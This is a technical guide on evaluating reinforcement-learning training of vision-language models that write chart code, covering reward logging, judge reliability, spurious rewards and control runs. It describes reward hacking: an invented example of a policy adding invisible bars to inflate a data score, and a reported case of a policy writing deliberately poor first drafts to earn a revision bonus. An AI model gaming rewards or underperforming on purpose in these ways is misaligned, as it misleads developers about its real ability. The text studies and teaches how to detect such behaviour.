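Once training starts, the total reward is the least informative number to plot. The developer logs each term separately, along with the share of programs that render, their length, and a metric that plays no part in training. Here that metric is the share of questions about the data that a VLM from another model family answers correctly from the rendered chart. Every 100 steps, the developer scores the same held-out charts:

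| Step | Encoder | Structure | Data | Reward | Programs that render | Tokens | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 92% | 620 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 97% | 600 | 69% |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 98% | 640 | 73% |
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 98% | 910 | 66% |

The reward rises throughout, but after step 200 nearly all of the increase comes from the data score. Programs grow by 270 tokens and the question score falls, so the developer inspects the code and pictures from the 20 highest-scoring rollouts. They contain transparent bars of many different heights at every position. The data score only checks that a bar of the right height exists, so surplus bars don't lower it, and because these bars are invisible, they don't affect the encoder score either. The developer changes the data score to ignore invisible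 bars and penalise surplus ones, then adds the exploit to the list of degenerate outputs to score before the next run.

Tang and colleagues describe a real case that shows why separate logs matter. Their policy writes a chart program, looks at the result and writes a second version. To encourage useful corrections, they tried a bonus of 0.1 for a second version that scored higher than the first:

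| | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| First version: code that runs (%) | 91.8 | 64.5 |
| First version: rule-based score | 81.8 | 66.7 |
| Second version: rule-based score | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| Average improvement when both versions run | 0.21 | 10.11 |

The policy had learned to write bad first versions. The final score looked normal and the improvement looked excellent, so the problem was visible only in the first version's score.

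Most warning signs also have innocent explanations:

| Pattern | If the policy is hacking | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, second metric falls | It exploits a flaw in the reward | The second metric suits the task badly |
| Programs get shorter | It leaves out detail | It has stopped looping or repeating code |
| Programs or reasoning get longer | It adds material that only the reward counts | It attempts more of the picture |
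| Rollouts become nearly identical | It has settled on one high-scoring template | It has solved these inputs |
| Training reward far above test reward | It exploits features of the training set | The test charts are harder or different |

Rodriguez and colleagues saw a harmless drop in output length. On difficult drawings, their 7-billion-parameter SFT model wrote about 2,800 tokens more than the reference, and reinforcement learning cut the excess to about 250 while the pictures improved. Tang and colleagues saw reasoning grow from about 200 tokens to 600 and then shrink below 100. The policy at first proposed around 30 revisions per chart and later discarded the incorrect ones.

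In the same project, the training reward reached 95 percent while the score on ChartMimic reached only 85. Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the two sets of charts. A developer can test that explanation by holding back some charts from the training source and scoring the policy on them. If it scores 95 on these as well, the gap comes from differences between the benchmark and the training source, but if it scores 85, the policy has overfitted to its training charts.

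A model can keep improving after its reward curve flattens. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, used an accuracy and format reward to train a VLM to find points in plots. The reward passed 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on denser plots kept rising until step 75.

Logging the terms separately also helps with rewards that are merely badly designed, such as the abandoned six-term reward in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, because the total can't show which terms conflict.

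### When the test repeats the reward

After training, a higher score on the reward itself is weak evidence, because raising it is what training does. The same applies to any test that measures nearly the same thing. The MSE that Rodriguez and colleagues report is a good example. Let the target and the rendered image have means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$, and correlation $r$. Then

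$$\text{MSE} = (\mu_a - \mu_b)^2 + \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2r\sigma_a\sigma_b.$$

If the policy gets the overall brightness and contrast right, the means are equal and both standard deviations are $\sigma$, so this becomes $2\sigma^2(1 - r)$. The pixel reward before clipping is

$$2r - 1 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\sigma^2}.$$

For a given target, the reward and the test then rank all such drawings identically. The DINO score overlaps with the reward less directly, because DreamSim uses a DINOv2 encoder. An error by that encoder may raise both the reward and the DINO score for the same drawing.

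The ablation of the rewards avoids part of this problem, because each run can be judged on a metric that its reward doesn't contain. The run trained only on DreamSim achieved 95 percent of the pixel run's improvement in MSE, and the run trained only on pixels achieved 98 percent of the DreamSim run's improvement in DINO similarity. This is better evidence of real progress than the main results, where the reward covers both metrics. It is still slightly optimistic, because the paper reports the best checkpoint of each run by test-set scores, when checkpoints should be chosen on a separate validation set.

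The overlap between the training reward and the test score is harder to dismiss for drawings made from captions. Qwen2.5-VL judged the drawings during training and also supplied the main test score, probably at a larger model size. After training on icon captions, that score rose from 3.77 to 4.13 out of 5 on icons, while CLIP similarity barely changed (30.09 to 30.28). Rodriguez and colleagues argue that CLIP is poorly suited to such drawings. The policy may also have learned what this family of judges prefers, and these two scores aren't enough to tell whether it did.

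People can. Tang and colleagues showed three annotators pairs of charts next to the original and counted a win when at least two preferred the same one. The most revealing comparison is with Qwen3-VL-235B, a far larger model:

| Measure | MM-ReCoder (7 billion parameters) | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based score, also used as a reward | 84.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o's score | 84.7 | 87.2 |
| Preferred by annotators (33% ties) | 19% | 48% |

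(The automatic scores are for two attempts per chart.)

The metric used as a reward ranked the wrong model higher, while GPT-4o's score ranked the models correctly, even though the policy had also been trained on scores from another judge with similar criteria. The annotators did prefer MM-ReCoder to ChartCoder, an earlier chart model trained by SFT (37 percent to 20), and to the 72-billion-parameter model that served as its judge (40 to 23).

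### How closely automatic scores follow human ratings

Human comparisons are slow, so most projects rely on automatic scores that someone has checked once against human judgments. *ChartMimic (2024)*, which introduced a benchmark, collected ratings from three people for each of 1,200 charts. *Aligned Multi-View Scripts for Universal Chart-to-Code Generation (2026)* compared three judge models with people on 100 charts. *ChartSync (2026)*, a chart-editing benchmark, had three experts rate 200 results.

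| Source | Automatic score | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| *ChartMimic* | Rules on parsed elements | 0.77 |
| *ChartMimic* | GPT-4o's overall score | 0.70 |
| *Aligned Multi-View Scripts for Universal Chart-to-Code Generation* | GPT-4o | 0.74 |
| *Aligned Multi-View Scripts for Universal Chart-to-Code Generation* | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 |
| *Aligned Multi-View Scripts for Universal Chart-to-Code Generation* | InternVL3.5-8B | 0.67 |
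| *ChartSync* | Best judge-based score | 0.89 |
| *IChart2Code* | Judge's overall score, interaction | 0.74 |
| *IChart2Code* | Judge with a task-specific rubric, interaction | 0.92 |
| *IChart2Code* | Judge with a task-specific rubric, appearance | 0.96 |

A checklist written for the task improves a judge a lot. *Vision2Code (2026)*, which covers several kinds of image-to-code task, also got its highest correlations from rubrics written for each dataset. Comparing the output with the reference matters too. *VegaChat (2026)* collected ratings from ten people on 171 charts, and a metric that ignores the reference chart tracked those ratings significantly less well than the other metrics did. That metric's scores were distributed more like the human ratings, so a similar distribution is weak evidence that a metric agrees with people.

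Disagreement between raters limits all of these correlations. Even a metric that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with the ratings only at the square root of their reliability. *Vision2Code* measured a reliability of 0.753 for one rater and 0.924 for the average of four, so the maximum correlations are 0.87 and 0.96. ChartMimic's correlation of 0.77, obtained with three raters, is probably well below its maximum.

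Like those from VC-RewardBench, these correlations compare outputs for *different* charts, not attempts at the same one. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 20 points across all charts but only 5 points within a group of attempts at the same chart. Errors large enough to lower a metric's overall correlation to 0.77 would then lower its correlation within the group to 0.29. With normally distributed scores, the metric would order two attempts correctly 59 percent of the time. An overall correlation of 0.92 would fall to 0.51 within the group, and the metric would order two attempts correctly 67 percent of the time. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic because errors that affect every attempt at a chart equally cancel out.

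A better way to check a reward is to show people two attempts at the same target and count how often the one they prefer also gets the higher reward. *ChartAnchor (2025)* validates its metrics with such pairs. In *From Charts to Code (2025)*, model judges ranked charts more reliably than they scored them, and they generally gave higher scores than people did. A constant overestimate does no harm in GRPO because it cancels out.

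Evaluating the policy with a second judge helps less than one might expect. In *Aligned Multi-View Scripts for Universal Chart-to-Code Generation*, Qwen3-VL-8B's scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, while the two judges' correlations with human ratings were only 0.70 and 0.74. If the human ratings captured everything the judges had in common, the correlation between the judges would be about 0.70 × 0.74 = 0.52. Noise in the ratings explains some of the difference, but the judges probably also share many errors, so a policy that exploits one judge's errors may score well with the other.

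### Gains from a reward without information

Even a real improvement on an independent test doesn't show that the content of the reward caused it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text-only model, on mathematics problems with several rewards, some of them deliberately useless:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
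| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin flip) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

On the face of it, the coin flip shouldn't work. If the reward is independent of the rollout, the policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)] = (\mathbb{E}[R] - b)\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)] = 0.$$

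Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the limits for a token with a probability of 0.9 are 0.72 and 1.08. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the upper limit never stops an increase, but the lower limit stops a decrease at 0.72. Over many random updates, this makes whatever the model already tends to do more common.

One such habit of this model is writing Python code as part of its reasoning without running it. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers without it. The share of answers with code rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, an increase to 90 percent would add about 8 points to overall accuracy, so this habit explains less than half of the gain.

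The rest is still in dispute, according to a review of the debate in *Checking the Checkers (2026)*. One rival explanation is that the model had already seen the test. It could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization? (2025)* adds that the starting score was probably too low because the prompt template didn't suit the untrained model, so part of the gain came from adapting to the template. Another account holds that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that stronger models benefit more. *Exploration vs Exploitation (2025)* finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are.

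A reward's effect depends on the starting model. Useless rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. On AIME 2025, a competition newer than the models, every reward other than the correct answer changed Qwen's score by between -0.4 and 4.5 points. *Probe with Participation Trophies (2026)* trained two checkpoints on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other.

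This is a concern for visual rewards because so many experiments use Qwen models. Rodriguez and colleagues also trained StarVector-1B, an SVG model with a different architecture, and its MSE fell from 4.60 to 3.46. Their method therefore doesn't depend on Qwen's pretraining, although this result doesn't show which part of the reward caused the improvement.

### Taking away the image

Nobody seems to have repeated the random-reward experiment on a VLM that writes code. In the closest test, Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM on geometry problems, keeping the reward but replacing every training image with a grey rectangle. When tested with real images, this model gained 12.5 points, compared with 23.8 for normal training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on grey rectangles achieved 78 percent of the normal gain. Much of the apparent improvement in vision can therefore come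 from learning to answer better.

Longer training on real images made the model worse at one visual skill. Over 400 steps, accuracy on the geometry benchmark rose from 17.5 percent to about 44 percent in two runs. But the share of pairs on which the model could locate a named point and read its coordinates fell from 45.5 percent to about 41 percent, a decline that could not be seen from the benchmark accuracy alone.

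Ye and colleagues tested whether a model uses the image by showing it pairs of images that differ in one fact and requiring correct answers to both. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice and always fails. They also built training problems that can't be solved without the image. After 30 steps of training on these, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.5 to 74.0 percent at finding an unnamed point in a crowded plot, while training without the images produced almost no improvement.

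The chart developer can use the same idea by giving the policy two copies of a chart, one with a bar at 52 and the other with that bar at 57, and checking that the programs it writes reflect the change.

### Control runs for the chart task

To find out what the reward taught, the developer trains several copies of the SFT model with the same charts, number of steps and settings, and changes one thing in each (again with invented results):

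| Run | Programs that render | Questions right |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 92% | 58% |
| Rewards shuffled among the rollouts in each group | 93% | 59% |
| Reward for rendering only | 98% | 64% |
| Full reward, computed against a different chart | 97% | 63% |
| Full reward, with a grey input image | 97% | 63% |
| Full reward, after the repair | 98% | 76% |

Shuffling the rewards keeps their sizes but breaks their link to the outputs, so it measures the effect of the algorithm alone. Comparing outputs with a different chart, or training with a grey image, can teach the policy only what charts have in common. Rewarding the policy only for code that runs produces 6 of the 18 points gained, so the other 12 are the best estimate of what comparing charts added.

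Repeated runs are needed to interpret such differences. If results vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8. The 12-point gap is much larger than that, but the one-point difference with shuffled rewards could be chance. Averaging three seeds per setup reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 1.6.

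Most teams can't afford six runs with three seeds each. The rendering-only run is the one to keep, because in many vision-to-code experiments part of the gain comes from the model more often writing code that executes without errors.
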